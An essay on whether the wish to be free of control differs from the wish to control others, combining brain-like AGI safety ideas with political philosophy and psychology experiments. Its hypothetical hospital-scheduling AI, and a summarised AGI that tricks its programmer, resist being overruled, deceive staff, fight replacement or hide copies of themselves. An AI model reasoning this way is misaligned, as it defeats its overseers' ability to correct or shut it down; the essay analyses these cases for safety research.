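# Wanting freedom from control and wanting power over others: the difference, and what it means for brain-like AGI

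## What are the two drives, and why does the difference matter for brain-like AGI?

Someone with a drive for freedom from control wants other people to be unable to decide for them, while someone with a drive for power over others wants to decide for other people or make them yield. The two are easy to confuse in English because "power" can mean both a manager's command over her staff and a self-employed plumber's freedom from having a manager. Whether the two drives are really one is a question for philosophy and psychology, but it also matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Some AI safety researchers are considering machines modeled on the human brain, and whoever builds one has to choose which human motives to copy.

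The drive for freedom from control ("freedom" for short) concerns what others can do to you, while the drive for power concerns what you can do to them. A tenant who wants a lease that the landlord cannot cancel on a whim has the first drive. A landlord who enjoys it when tenants ask permission to hang a picture has the second. Even a tenant whose kindly landlord never interferes may want the lease, because he wants what political philosophers call non-domination, the condition in which nobody holds unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it.

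Behaviour often doesn't show which drive is behind it. Suppose an AI that schedules a hospital's operating theatres learns from staff messages that the head of surgery is about to overrule its plan for Thursday, and that the hospital will replace it in the spring. If it then tries to keep its plan in force, several explanations are possible, and each calls for a different fix. It may dislike having someone else decide for it, it may like deciding for the surgeons, or it may have no feelings about control and simply predict that more patients will get their operations under its own plan.

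### Brain-like AGI and its reward function

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical version that would learn and plan by the same principles as the human brain. In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), part of an introductory series on brain-like AGI, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into regions that have to learn their jobs and regions that don't. He calls the first group the Learning Subsystem. It makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and its outputs are useless at the start of life but improve with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. The genome specifies its circuitry.

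The Steering Subsystem does some jobs alone, such as raising goosebumps in the cold. It also sends signals to the Learning Subsystem. The most important of these is reward, which marks things as going well or badly. Byrnes gives an example he admits is oversimplified. Humans and squirrels have roughly similar learning machinery in the cortex, but the human brainstem rewards gaining social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts in the autumn, so they grow up wanting different things.

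The reward function is the rule that assigns these marks. Evolution shaped the one in the human brain, and programmers would write the one in a brain-like AGI. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes's 2026 summary of the revised series, explains that programmers can put whatever reward function they like in the source code. He traces every human desire, including compassion and the love of justice, directly or indirectly to the reward function. His example is MuZero, a program that learns to play games. If its reward were fixed at zero, it would make random moves forever.

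Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent one is 5 to 25 years away, though he says it could come sooner or later. *The technical alignment problem* argues that today's large language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, so good behaviour in a chatbot is no evidence about a system that learns from reward as a brain does. Byrnes's view of the brain is also disputed. He counts most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, among its opponents, because they hold that the cortex comes with specialised modules already in place. If they are right, human motives are probably spread more widely through the brain than his view implies, and are harder to edit.

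In Byrnes's account, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to abstract concepts such as debt or popularity, which the Learning Subsystem acquires later. Freedom and power are surely concepts of this kind. Byrnes also warns against expecting innate circuits to match English words for emotions and drives one to one, and this applies to both drives here. People can recognise the wish we call a "drive for power" in themselves and others, but it may not have its own innate circuit.

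### Innate, learned and instrumental wanting

An agent can come to want freedom or power in more than one way. The most direct is an innate drive, in which built-in circuitry rewards freedom or power for its own sake, as it rewards eating when hungry. Suppose the hospital's programmers copied into the reward function a human circuit that produces a bad signal whenever another agent blocks one's plans. The scheduler would then dislike the head of surgery's decision as a person dislikes stubbing a toe, regardless of how the decision affected patients. A circuit that produced a good signal whenever surgeons gave way would be the matching innate drive for power. Byrnes says he does not know whether the human genome installs desires for power and influence directly.

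A learned value doesn't need such a circuit. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning processes that run side by side. One updates beliefs, as when a person learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala without coming to want anything new. The other updates desires based on reward, so someone who finds a new activity very pleasant will want to do it again. This process can also remove desires, as when a depressed person stops enjoying an old hobby and then stops wanting to do it.

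For example, an AI that schedules operations might have a reward function that counts completed operations and includes nothing about who makes decisions. If the head of surgery overrules it forty times, and a theatre stands empty for an hour on most of those days, the second process ties being overruled to poor reward, and the AI begins to dislike even the prospect of it. This dislike could outlast its cause. Byrnes points out that people who avoid cigarettes for fear of addiction never have the experience that would give them the craving. Similarly, a scheduler that avoided being overruled would never discover that a new head of surgery has better judgement than the last one.

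The remaining way is to want freedom or power only as a means to another goal. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to make the same few means attractive. *Instrumental Convergence*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, compares this to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop. It considers letting her reprogram it, predicts that cancer is then less likely to be cured, and drops the idea. It considers tricking her, predicts that it can then continue its work, and starts to plan the details. The hospital scheduler, which wants operations to go ahead, would decide to deceive the head of surgery by the same reasoning, even though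 its reward function doesn't reward freedom or command. Byrnes also lists money and influence as convergent means, so the same reasoning can lead an AGI to seek power.

He adds that this outcome is not inevitable. It comes from preferences about the future state of the world, especially in the distant future, because efforts to stay switched on and gain influence only have time to help in the long run. An agent can also have a mixture of preferences, as people do.

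Wanting something for itself can look identical from outside to wanting it as a means to something else. Byrnes contrasts someone who wants to live as long as possible because life is wonderful with a sick and exhausted writer who refuses to die before finishing a novel. Only the writer would accept death once the novel was done. For AGI, he considers the instrumental kind of wanting the harder problem. Programmers can leave a drive out of the reward function, but that doesn't prevent instrumental wants, which nobody writes in.

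### Two paths to a safe system

Byrnes sees two broad ways to make a brain-like AGI safe. On the "controlled" path, the designers have a specific idea of what the AGI should try to do, and they choose the reward function and other techniques to bring that about. They might want it to invent a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, or to do whatever the user asks. Many versions call for corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, change and shutdown by the people responsible for the system. On the "social-instinct" path, the designers shape the goals indirectly. They work out how the innate drives behind human sympathy, guilt and fairness operate, improve them where they can, and install them. They trust the resulting goals because they understand the process that produced them.

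The two paths can overlap, and Byrnes recommends work on both while the feasibility of each remains unknown. He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts, since humans at least prove that such minds can exist. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) gives the underlying argument that if humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and if humans can't, the prospects are bad whatever anyone builds. The argument depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently" human-like, because nobody intends to copy every human drive.

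Byrnes mentions schadenfreude, teenage rebellion, rage and lust for power in passing as instincts that designers would probably want to leave out. Lust for power is a desire to control others, while teenage rebellion is mostly a desire not to be controlled by one's parents. A fifteen-year-old who slams her bedroom door wants her mother out of the room, but doesn't want to control her mother. Designers who left out both instincts simply as bad behaviour would be removing two different drives, and might have different reasons for removing each.

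Byrnes thinks that no part of the human social instincts is essential to general intelligence. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who plan and reason well with very unusual social instincts. This is fairly good evidence that a mind can work without compassion or guilt, but weaker evidence that it can work without the drive for power. By his own description, these people keep a strong interest in manipulating others, so they are a poor guide to what a mind that did not care about power would be like.

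### Three senses of "autonomy"

Discussions of freedom and control, in people and in AI, rely heavily on the word "autonomy", which has at least three meanings. In self-determination theory, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's psychological account of motivation, it means acting willingly. Van Assche, van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues (2018), in *Are the benefits of autonomy satisfaction and the costs of autonomy frustration...*, define it as the extent to which people accept, endorse and stand behind their own actions, and note that the theory does not equate it with independence. A junior doctor who agrees with a consultant's order and carries it out is acting autonomously, although the consultant made the decision. One who compulsively defies every order may not be, since the theory counts inner compulsion, like outside pressure, as a threat to autonomy.

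Self-determination theory also treats autonomy as a need, meaning that people benefit from having it and are harmed when others thwart it. A need in this sense differs from a drive, because people might benefit from something they hardly want. Van Assche and colleagues surveyed 224 young South African adults and 156 Belgian prisoners to test whether people who want autonomy more also gain more from having it and suffer more when it is frustrated. They found some evidence of this among the South Africans, mostly for the desire that people stated openly, but no consistent pattern among the prisoners, and they drew no firm conclusions. Evidence that people thrive on autonomy is therefore only weak evidence of how strongly they want it, and weaker evidence of whether they want independence. It is also hard to compare with research on the desire for power, which largely belongs to an older tradition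 that sorts motives into power, affiliation and achievement. Van Assche and colleagues point out that these motives do not match the needs in self-determination theory.

The second meaning is independence from others, which is what the drive for freedom aims at. The third comes from engineering, where an autonomous vehicle or software agent is one that runs without supervision. This describes how the system operates and implies nothing about what it wants. A scheduler that rearranges operating theatres all night unsupervised may be indifferent to supervision, while one that needs a nurse's approval for every change may be intent on getting rid of the nurse's oversight.

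The first sense is useful to designers. A scheduler that accepted the staff's right to overrule it as one of its own values would be acting autonomously in the psychologists' sense when it gave way to them, even though it would have no independence and wouldn't want any.

### Four combinations

If the two drives are separate, an agent could have either without the other. The table shows the possible combinations as pure types, though real people would have each drive to some degree.

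| Drives | A human type | The hospital AI, on learning of the overruling and the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A contented orchestra player who follows the conductor and has no wish to conduct | Accepts the new plan for Thursday and helps to hand over to its successor |
| Freedom only | A smallholder who wants the landlord off his land and would not take tenants himself | Tries to escape the overruling and the replacement, but has no wish to run the surgeons' lives |
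| Power only | A sergeant who obeys officers gladly and relishes commanding recruits | Takes the overruling calmly, but hates to lose its say over who operates and when |
| Both | A warlord who answers to nobody and rules a valley | Fights both decisions and tries to bring the surgeons under its own rules |

The first row holds only as long as nothing else the AI wants gives it a reason to resist. A scheduler with neither drive but a strong enough preference for finishing operations could behave like any of the schedulers in the other three rows. The second row has a problem too, because the easiest way for the scheduler to stop a surgeon from overruling it may be to gain some power over the surgeon.

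The rows also show what a partial edit of the reward function would leave behind. If programmers removed only the lust for power, they would be aiming for a system like the smallholder, which has no ambition to rule anyone but might still hide a copy of itself to avoid replacement. Removing only the rebelliousness would mean aiming for a system like the sergeant, which takes correction well but is dangerous to anyone under its command. Whether such an edit is feasible depends on the brain's reward circuits, and Byrnes believes some of them are separable.

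The public may judge the two systems differently. Byrnes expects the idea that AGIs deserve rights, independence and assertiveness to become more popular, for better or worse. The smallholder wants that kind of independence, and people who would never accept an AI that ruled them might accept one that nobody could overrule.

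## Can someone want not to be ruled without wanting to rule?

In *The Prince* (1513), Machiavelli divides every city into the nobles, who want to rule and oppress the people, and the people, who want not to be ruled or oppressed by the nobles. Owl Eyes' online translation of the chapter, *Of the Civil Princedom*, calls these desires "two opposed humours", a term from an old medical theory that explained health and temperament by the balance of fluids in the body. On this picture, the people's desire is a separate desire, not a weaker version of the nobles'. A baker can hate having a nobleman's steward set the price of bread without wanting to set prices in anyone else's shop.

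In *Discourses on the First Decade of Titus Livius*, his commentary on a historian of early Rome, Machiavelli asks whether the nobles or the common people make safer guardians of public freedom. The Romans chose the people, and he first gives the argument for their choice, which is that liberty should be guarded by those who least want to usurp it. In the translation on IntraText, a digital library, the nobles have "a great desire to dominate" and the people "a desire not to be dominated". The people are also "less hopeful of usurping" liberty, and since they can't take it for themselves, they don't let others take it.

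Machiavelli's claim that the people guard liberty well because they have no hope of seizing it is about opportunity more than desire. Their modest ambitions may come from their position, and a baker who grew rich enough to have that hope might start to want what the nobles want. So Machiavelli clearly distinguishes the desire to rule from the desire not to be ruled, but he leaves it uncertain whether they belong to two kinds of people or to the same people in different circumstances.

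### Having no master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has built a theory of political freedom around what Machiavelli's people want. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, he traced the idea to the Romans, for whom a free person was someone without a boss, or *dominus*. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines interfering with someone's choice as removing an option, replacing it (for instance, by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. It defines domination as having the power to interfere more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but who lets her say what she likes at election time. Because she can do so only with her employer's permission, she has what Pettit calls latitude, not liberty.

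The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Under what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, so this slave would be largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that he would also be freer than the slaves of a cruel master down the road, and that a slave who learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side would become freer as he got better at it. Many people find this hard to accept, because the master could still whip the slave tomorrow. On Pettit's view, the slave is unfree until laws or institutions take that power away. Joseph Priestley made a similar point in 1769 about the lightly governed American colonies, arguing that if the people of England could compel them to pay one penny, they could compel them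 to pay their last.

### Everyone can be free of masters at once

Some liberties can't be shared. If every landlord were free to evict anyone on a whim, no tenant could be sure of a home. Pettit therefore limits his ideal to "basic liberties", the choices that matter for flourishing in a particular society, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. He also requires that each person be able to exercise any of these while everyone else exercises theirs. He asks only for enough protection that people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to someone because of that person's power to interfere.

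Suppose three farmers, Ruth, Owen and Pilar, have fields along one irrigation channel. Ruth's field is furthest upstream, and she can cut off the others' water whenever she likes by closing her sluice gate. The argument that everyone can be free of masters, using Pettit's definitions, goes as follows.

1. A person has a master if some other agent can interfere with her basic liberties at will. Owen and Pilar have a master, Ruth, even if she never touches the gate.
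2. A person is free if no agent has that power over her. Everyone is therefore free if nobody has that power over anybody.
3. The farmers can bring this about. They fit a lock that opens and closes the gate on a fixed timetable, which no one farmer can change. Ruth loses her power over the others, but she keeps her own water and nobody gains the power to cut it off.
4. A person is a master if she has that power over at least one other person. Ruth therefore can't be a master unless Owen or Pilar has one.

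All three could be masters. Ruth might control Owen's water, while Owen controls the only road to Pilar's field and Pilar controls the electricity for Ruth's pump. But each of them would also have a master. Everyone can be free at once, but nobody can be a master unless someone else is unfree.

This shows that the two aims are different, because different arrangements satisfy them. The lock gives Owen everything he wants if he wants only to be safe from Ruth, but it doesn't help him if he wants to run the gate himself. He could still have both aims, just as someone can be both hungry and thirsty. The argument also doesn't show that someone who at first wants only freedom will never come to want power to protect it, because that is a claim about how people behave.

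It also matters whose freedom a person wants. Before the farmers fit the lock, Ruth is already free of masters. She could value that freedom highly and still hate the lock. A Roman citizen who owned slaves was in the same position. Simpson (2017) recalls in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that the republican tradition restricted the privileges of the free person to aristocratic men. Pettit wants non-domination for every citizen, and quotes Cicero's remark that liberty which "isn't equal throughout" is not liberty. Someone who wants non-domination only for himself can consistently want to be a master, but someone who wants it for everyone can't. The drive for freedom is a desire for one's own freedom. Wanting the same for strangers looks more like a moral conviction, and an agent could have the drive without the conviction.

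### Minding interference and minding unused power

The contrast between Berlin and Pettit also suggests that the drive for freedom can be weaker or stronger. Someone with the weaker drive dislikes actual interference, such as a landlady turning off her lodger's heating. Someone with the stronger drive dislikes being subject to another person's power even when it goes unused, so the lodger would mind that her landlady could turn off the heating, whether or not she ever does.

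Some testimony supports the stronger form. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote in 1855 that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". An older (2003) version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* appeals to how readers feel when their welfare depends on someone else's decision and they have no recourse against it. *Being Free, Feeling Free*, a philosophical paper on race, gender and domination, gives everyday examples, such as the many women in London who avoid jogging at dusk for fear of sexual assault, even though the probability of an attack may be low. None of this isolates the stronger form. Douglass had also suffered the "incidents", and the joggers fear an attack as well as other people's power to attack them.

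Pettit's work includes a case of interference without domination. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she pleads and he refuses, he interferes with her choice but doesn't dominate her, because he is acting on her instructions.

| Situation | Actual interference | Unchecked power | Who minds |
|---|---|---|---|
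| A cruel master | Yes | Yes | People with either form |
| A kindly master who never interferes | No | Yes | People with the stronger form |
| Bob refuses to hand over the key tonight | Yes | No | People with the weaker form |
| A hermit on an island that no boat visits | No | No | Nobody |

The third row shows that the two forms aren't just different amounts of one feeling, because someone might hate being in another person's power and be quite content with Bob. Most people probably have some of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community whose known, non-arbitrary rules regulate its members' lives in minute detail. Nobody there is subject to arbitrary power, but most people wouldn't want to live there.

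The stronger form also requires more complex thinking. To dislike interference, you may only need to notice that something has blocked your plan. To dislike unused power, you have to think about what another agent could do if it wanted to. Pettit points out that people can be under someone's power and find out only afterwards, so the drive must respond to the belief that someone has power, not to the power itself. If Byrnes is right that the brain's innate circuitry has no direct access to abstract concepts, the weaker form is a better candidate for an innate drive, and the stronger form is more likely to be learned. This is a guess, but it would matter for an AI, because the hospital scheduler with only the weaker form would not mind people having an off-switch or a right to overrule it if they never used either.

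### Is it only the fear of probable interference?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of freedom as non-interference, deny that Pettit has found a separate kind of freedom. They think people value non-domination for its security, meaning a low probability that anyone will interfere with them now or later. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that a slave's kindly master will turn cruel this year, and the same chance that a gang will seize a free labourer in a rough district. If freedom depends only on expected interference, and the two harms are equally bad, the slave and the labourer are equally free. Kramer also imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone but lives alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours, but denies that the giant makes them less free.

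Pettit replies that you can make interference unlikely by improving the master's character or by reducing his power over you, and that it matters which you choose. He also distinguishes between two sorts of possibility. A thug might one day move into your street, and you should worry about this in proportion to how likely it is. Your landlord, however, is already able to evict you. You can worry about how likely he is to do it, but you also have a reason to object to the fact that he can, and this reason would remain if the likelihood fell close to zero. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, add that republicans don't ignore probability. They want to protect people whatever the powerful happen to want, and they want this protection to be as probable as possible.

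Simpson, who has some sympathy with Carter and Kramer, suspects that the two sides disagree only about words. He compares "She will not interfere, but she could" with "She could interfere, but she will not". People who hear the first tend to side with Pettit, and people who hear the second with his critics. This is a fair assessment of the dispute about the word "freedom", but experiments could answer the corresponding question about the drive. If people would give something up to be rid of a master who they were certain would never interfere, they have the stronger form of the drive. If they wouldn't, their apparent hatred of unused power is probably just fear that it will be used.

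### Could a coalition always dominate you?

Simpson's own objection is more radical. He argues that nobody can ever have the freedom Pettit describes. Pettit holds that a check on power must come from outside the powerful person's own will, because if a good conscience were enough, a kind master's slave would be free. Simpson asks what follows from this when several people could act together.

Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave on her own, but any two could do it together. In one version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse. The slave is clearly at the mercy of those two, since only one of them would have to change her mind. In another version, all three are benevolent. Two masters would now have to change their minds, but the slave still has reason to stay on their good side, because only their goodwill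 protects him. He compares the slave to a Dalit, a member of a group that the Indian caste system treated as "untouchable", who draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. Even if every villager has sincerely rejected caste, only their own convictions stop them from attacking him together.

This applies to everyone who lives among other people, including kings and generals. Simpson argues that Pettit can't avoid this problem by denying that loose groups have power before they organise, because Pettit relies on one such group, the people, to keep the state in check by being ready to resist it. So either loose groups have real power and your neighbours dominate you, or they don't and the state dominates you because the people can't keep it in check.

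Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has power over you only if it is already in a position to use it. Its members must not only want to attack you but also know that they share this wish and know of a plan for acting on it. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past many houses. Any two residents could overpower her, but even if two of them secretly wanted to, neither would know about the other, and in a healthy society it would be risky to ask around. They contrast her with an African American who enters a café in a southern US state in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will back it up, so they dominate him even if nobody says a word. Lovett and Pettit apply the same test to popular control of the state. Citizens in a good democracy know that others will support them against an abusive government,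 and the norms that make this possible also make it hard to gang up on a random individual.

I find the reply convincing for the jogger, but much less so for the three masters.

Lovett and Pettit concede that three masters could easily form a plan, and that the slave might therefore have good reason to fear them. They attribute this fear to the probability that the masters will gain power over him, not to any power they already have. But Carter and Kramer give the same kind of explanation for the fear of domination in general. The slave's situation hardly changes when two masters have the short conversation that turns a possible team into a capable one. Moen (2023) concludes in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague for a definitive verdict.

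If Simpson is right, the lock on Ruth's gate doesn't make anyone free, because Owen and Pilar could always break it together. Wanting not to be ruled would still differ from wanting to rule, since a slave who wants the masters not to gang up on him isn't asking for slaves of his own. But someone with the stronger form of the drive for freedom could fully satisfy it only by living alone. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue. Whether someone with this drive can live contentedly among others then depends on whether they find trust in other people's decency enough.

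### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that Pettit has misidentified what is wrong with having a master. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that many familiar political ideas rest on a claim against inferiority, that is, against standing below anyone else. Being in someone's power is one way to be inferior. Others are having less power than someone else over third parties and receiving less regard for no good reason. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) describes a society where drivers give lifts to white hitchhikers and never to Black ones. Refusing someone a lift doesn't seem to be interference, yet the white hitchhikers plainly have more power. He calls the concern with domination "an unstable amalgam" of a wish for protection from invasion and an objection to social hierarchy.

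Pettit answers that slaves complain mainly about their master's power, and only secondarily about their rank. He also objects that, in Kolodny's theory, one person's greater power makes another inferior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits to it. Pettit applies this to Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If inferiority were the whole problem, Nora would have no complaint as long as Torvald was entirely well-meaning and perhaps regretted the power the law gives him. Pettit thinks she would still have a complaint, because Torvald would still have the power.

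Slavery doesn't help us choose between the two views, because it is wrong in so many ways at once. The hitchhikers example supports Kolodny's view better, while Nora's supports Pettit's, so people may well object both to being dominated and to being inferior. The wish not to be anyone's inferior is therefore another candidate motive, and it is easy to mistake for the drive for freedom. Everyone can satisfy this wish at once by being equals, which isn't true of the wish to be above others. But the wish not to be inferior is closer to the desire for power than Owen's wish for a lock is, because someone who hates being at the bottom can escape either by abolishing the ranks or by climbing them, which leaves somebody else below.

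### Controlling the controller

Pettit's remedy for domination also requires people to have some power. Bob doesn't dominate Andrea, because she controls how he uses the key. Pettit thinks that a state can likewise interfere with its citizens without dominating them if they control how it does so. He thinks each citizen should have an equal share of influence over the government. A citizen can't demand a larger share, because she would then dominate the others.

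On this account, being free involves having some power. If the farmers vote on the timetable for the gate, Owen is safe from Ruth partly because he helps decide when she gets her water. An equal vote should satisfy someone who wants only freedom but not someone who wants power, which gives a rough way to tell the two drives apart. However, an equal vote may not offer much protection. Simpson and Kolodny both doubt that one citizen's tiny share of influence amounts to control over anything. Owen has one vote in three, but a citizen of a large country has one in many millions, and might reasonably want a bigger share just to feel safe.

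Not all republicans think that people must control the power they are subject to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view, on which power stops being arbitrary when effective rules that everyone knows reliably constrain it, whoever enforces them. On this view, if a court set the timetable for the gate and forbade Ruth to touch it, Owen would be free without any say over her water. If he accepted this happily, that would be good evidence that he had wanted only protection. If he still asked for a vote, he might want some control over the gate, or he might only be worried about who controls the court.

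## When people seek power, do they want command or independence?

A nurse who applies to become ward manager may want to decide how the other nurses work, or she may want the current manager to stop deciding how she works. The promotion would probably give her some of both, so her application doesn't show which she wants. Psychologists and economists have tried to separate the two motives by offering people control over others without extra freedom, or freedom without control over others. They then see which one people choose, which one they will pay for, and which one makes them stop wanting power.

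Psychologists call control over others "influence" or "social power", and freedom from others' control "autonomy" or "personal power". In these studies, "autonomy" means independence rather than acting willingly.

### What satisfies the wish for power

Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016), in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, ran nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. They proposed that people can experience the same high position as giving them influence or independence. Some studies measured how people experienced power and how much they wanted it, and others changed the experience to see how it affected the desire. People who experienced power as independence wanted it more, while experiencing it as influence didn't predict wanting it. Gaining independence reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not.

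The finding about what reduces the desire for power is more informative, because what satisfies a desire is evidence of what the person wanted. If the nurse loses interest in the promotion once the hospital lets her set her own shifts, she probably wanted independence. If she loses interest once it gives her two students to supervise, she probably wanted influence. Lammers and colleagues found that most people are like the nurse in the first case, and concluded that people want power to be masters of their own lives.

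An earlier pair of experiments found a similar result by observing what people did. In *Striving for personal power as a basis for social power dynamics* (Van Dijke and Poppe, 2006), each participant made decisions alongside a partner, whom the experimenters in fact simulated. Each had some control over the other's decisions, and the experimenters varied the two amounts separately, so either could have more control or both could have the same. Participants could then change these amounts. They mostly reduced the partner's control over them and did not increase their own control over the partner. Those who were already far more powerful than the partner even gave up some of their control. The results were similar in a second experiment, in which the partner's decisions conflicted with the participant's.

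This is hard to explain if most people want as much influence as they can get. But someone who wanted only independence would have no reason to give up control over her partner, so the most powerful participants must have had another motive. Perhaps they thought the arrangement was unfair, or didn't want the responsibility.

Inesi, Botti and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Power and Choice* that power over others and choice in one's own life both satisfy a need for control, so people who lack one will want more of the other. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes some of their six experiments. In one, participants read about either a boss or an employee and imagined how they would feel in that role. Those who had imagined being an employee were willing to drive further or wait longer to buy ice cream or glasses from a shop with fifteen options instead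 of one with three. In other experiments, people who had little choice expressed more desire for a high-power position. People were content with either power or choice, and having both made them only a little more content.

Inesi and colleagues concluded that power over others can stand in for choice, which seems to conflict with Lammers and colleagues' finding that influence doesn't satisfy the desire for power. But an imagined boss both tells the staff what to do and has fewer people telling her what to do, so the participants may have been responding to her independence alone. The experiments in the other direction, on whether choice can stand in for power, fit Lammers and colleagues' finding well. Choosing between fifteen flavours of ice cream gives people no influence over others, so if having more such choices makes them less keen on a powerful position, they can't have wanted the position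 mainly in order to command.

### Does influence bring independence?

People who seek high positions for the sake of independence must expect those positions to provide it. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017) tested whether they do in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* They asked 298 students, most of them women, to spend seven minutes writing about a past occasion. Each group wrote about a different one: a time when they had control over others, had no control over others, were controlled by nobody, were controlled by somebody, or last went grocery shopping. The students then rated how much influence and independence they had on that occasion. Leach and colleagues combined these ratings with data from 498 people in earlier studies by Lammers, including 205 Americans and 181 Indians from the 2016 research.

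The table shows how independent people felt when they had control over others. Differences are in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| People who recalled controlling others, compared with people who recalled… | Difference in felt independence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody controlling them | 1.41 higher | 0.78 to 2.04 |
| Having no control over others | 0.15 higher | −0.47 to 0.77 |
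| Grocery shopping | 0.09 lower | −0.69 to 0.51 |
| Nobody controlling them | 0.70 lower | −1.29 to −0.11 |

People in charge of others felt about as independent as people buying groceries. They felt much freer than people under someone else's control, so gaining influence might restore lost independence, but it didn't seem to add any beyond the ordinary level. This surprised Leach and colleagues, who had expected influence to bring independence. However, the middle two intervals are wide, so the data are still consistent with a moderate benefit. People also chose which occasions to write about, and students may have remembered babysitting or captaining a team more often than running a company.

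Lacking independence and lacking influence had different effects. People controlled by someone else felt about as little influence as people who recalled having no control over others, but the second group felt much more independent (by 1.13 standard deviations). A smallholder with no tenants can be free without being in charge of anyone, but it is hard to be in charge of others while somebody else makes your decisions. In a follow-up survey of 266 students, influence and independence were only weakly correlated (0.21). The correlation was stronger among students who had little of either and mostly disappeared among those who had a lot.

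Leach and colleagues suggest that responsibility explains why influence brings so little independence. Modern managers have to consider their staff's wishes, and their own superiors evaluate them. A nurse who becomes ward manager can write the rota, but she also has to deal with every sick call and answer to the hospital's director when the ward is short of staff. The last of the nine studies by Lammers and colleagues gave some indication that this is different at the very top of organisations, where people have nobody above them. Leach and colleagues also suggest that people overestimate the freedom that power brings because tyrants and rich bankers come to mind more easily than harried middle managers. If so, this would help to explain why gaining influence doesn't satisfy the desire for power, since people would find themselves no freer than before and still want the freedom they expected.

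Influence and independence also seem to go with different ways of treating other people. In three surveys, of 793 Polish adults, 445 American employees and 557 Polish employees, those who felt they had more power over others reported somewhat more verbal aggression or more willingness to exploit people. Those who felt more in control of their own lives reported somewhat less, after the researchers adjusted for the tendency of the two feelings to occur together. Senior staff had more of both feelings than junior staff, and the two effects largely cancelled out, so rank by itself made little difference to either behaviour. The correlations were small, and they don't show that feeling powerful makes people aggressive, since aggressive people may be more inclined to think of themselves as powerful. The surveys also measured control over one's life, which is not quite the same as independence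 from others, because someone could keep that control by dominating everyone who might threaten it.

### Putting a price on the right to decide

Economists prefer to see what people will give up for independence, because it is easy to say that you value it. In many of their experiments, a "principal" can keep the right to make a decision that affects both players' earnings, or hand it to an "agent". Fehr, Herz and Wilkening found in 2013 that principals often kept the right even when handing it over would have earned both players more.

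Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured this reluctance by how much more the principals gave up to keep the right to decide than their interest in money and their attitude to risk could justify. Suppose that Maya can keep a decision and face a gamble on her earnings that she values at £9, or hand it over and face one that she values at £10. If she is only just willing to keep the decision, holding the right must be worth £1 to her, beyond what it earns. They found that this value was positive on average, and higher when more money was at stake and when the two players' interests were more closely aligned. They also argued that attitudes to risk, dislike of losses, concern for the other player and an illusion of control could not explain it.

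But they acknowledged they couldn't tell what the principals were paying for. A principal who keeps the right determines the agent's earnings and also prevents the agent from determining the principal's. Maya's £1 might therefore reflect a drive for power, a drive for freedom, or both.

In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) tried to separate these motives by asking whose preferences determine the outcome. You have freedom if your own outcome would have been different had your preferences been different. If a waiter offers you two identical bowls of soup, you have a choice but no freedom in this sense, because you would get the same soup whatever you preferred. You have power if your preferences determine someone else's outcome, and you face interference if someone else's preferences determine yours. In their example of a strict hierarchy, the person at the top has freedom and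 power and faces no interference, while the person at the bottom has neither and faces interference.

Their terms differ from the ones used so far. They use "freedom" to mean having a real choice, and the drive for freedom is closer to what they call a dislike of interference. They count even a kind master's slave as facing interference, because his life would go differently if the master's wishes changed, so their "interference" is closer to what Pettit calls domination.

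In Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment, one player in each pair bid in an auction for the right to make a choice that affected both players' earnings. If he lost, the other player made the choice. The researchers varied how much freedom and power the right gave the winner, and how much interference it spared him, from round to round. People who bid high mainly when winning protects them from the other player probably dislike interference, while those who bid high mainly when winning lets them decide the other player's earnings probably like power. A cautious player might also bid high just to avoid uncertainty, so the researchers measured each player's attitude to risk in a separate game and calculated what he would have bid if risk were his only concern.

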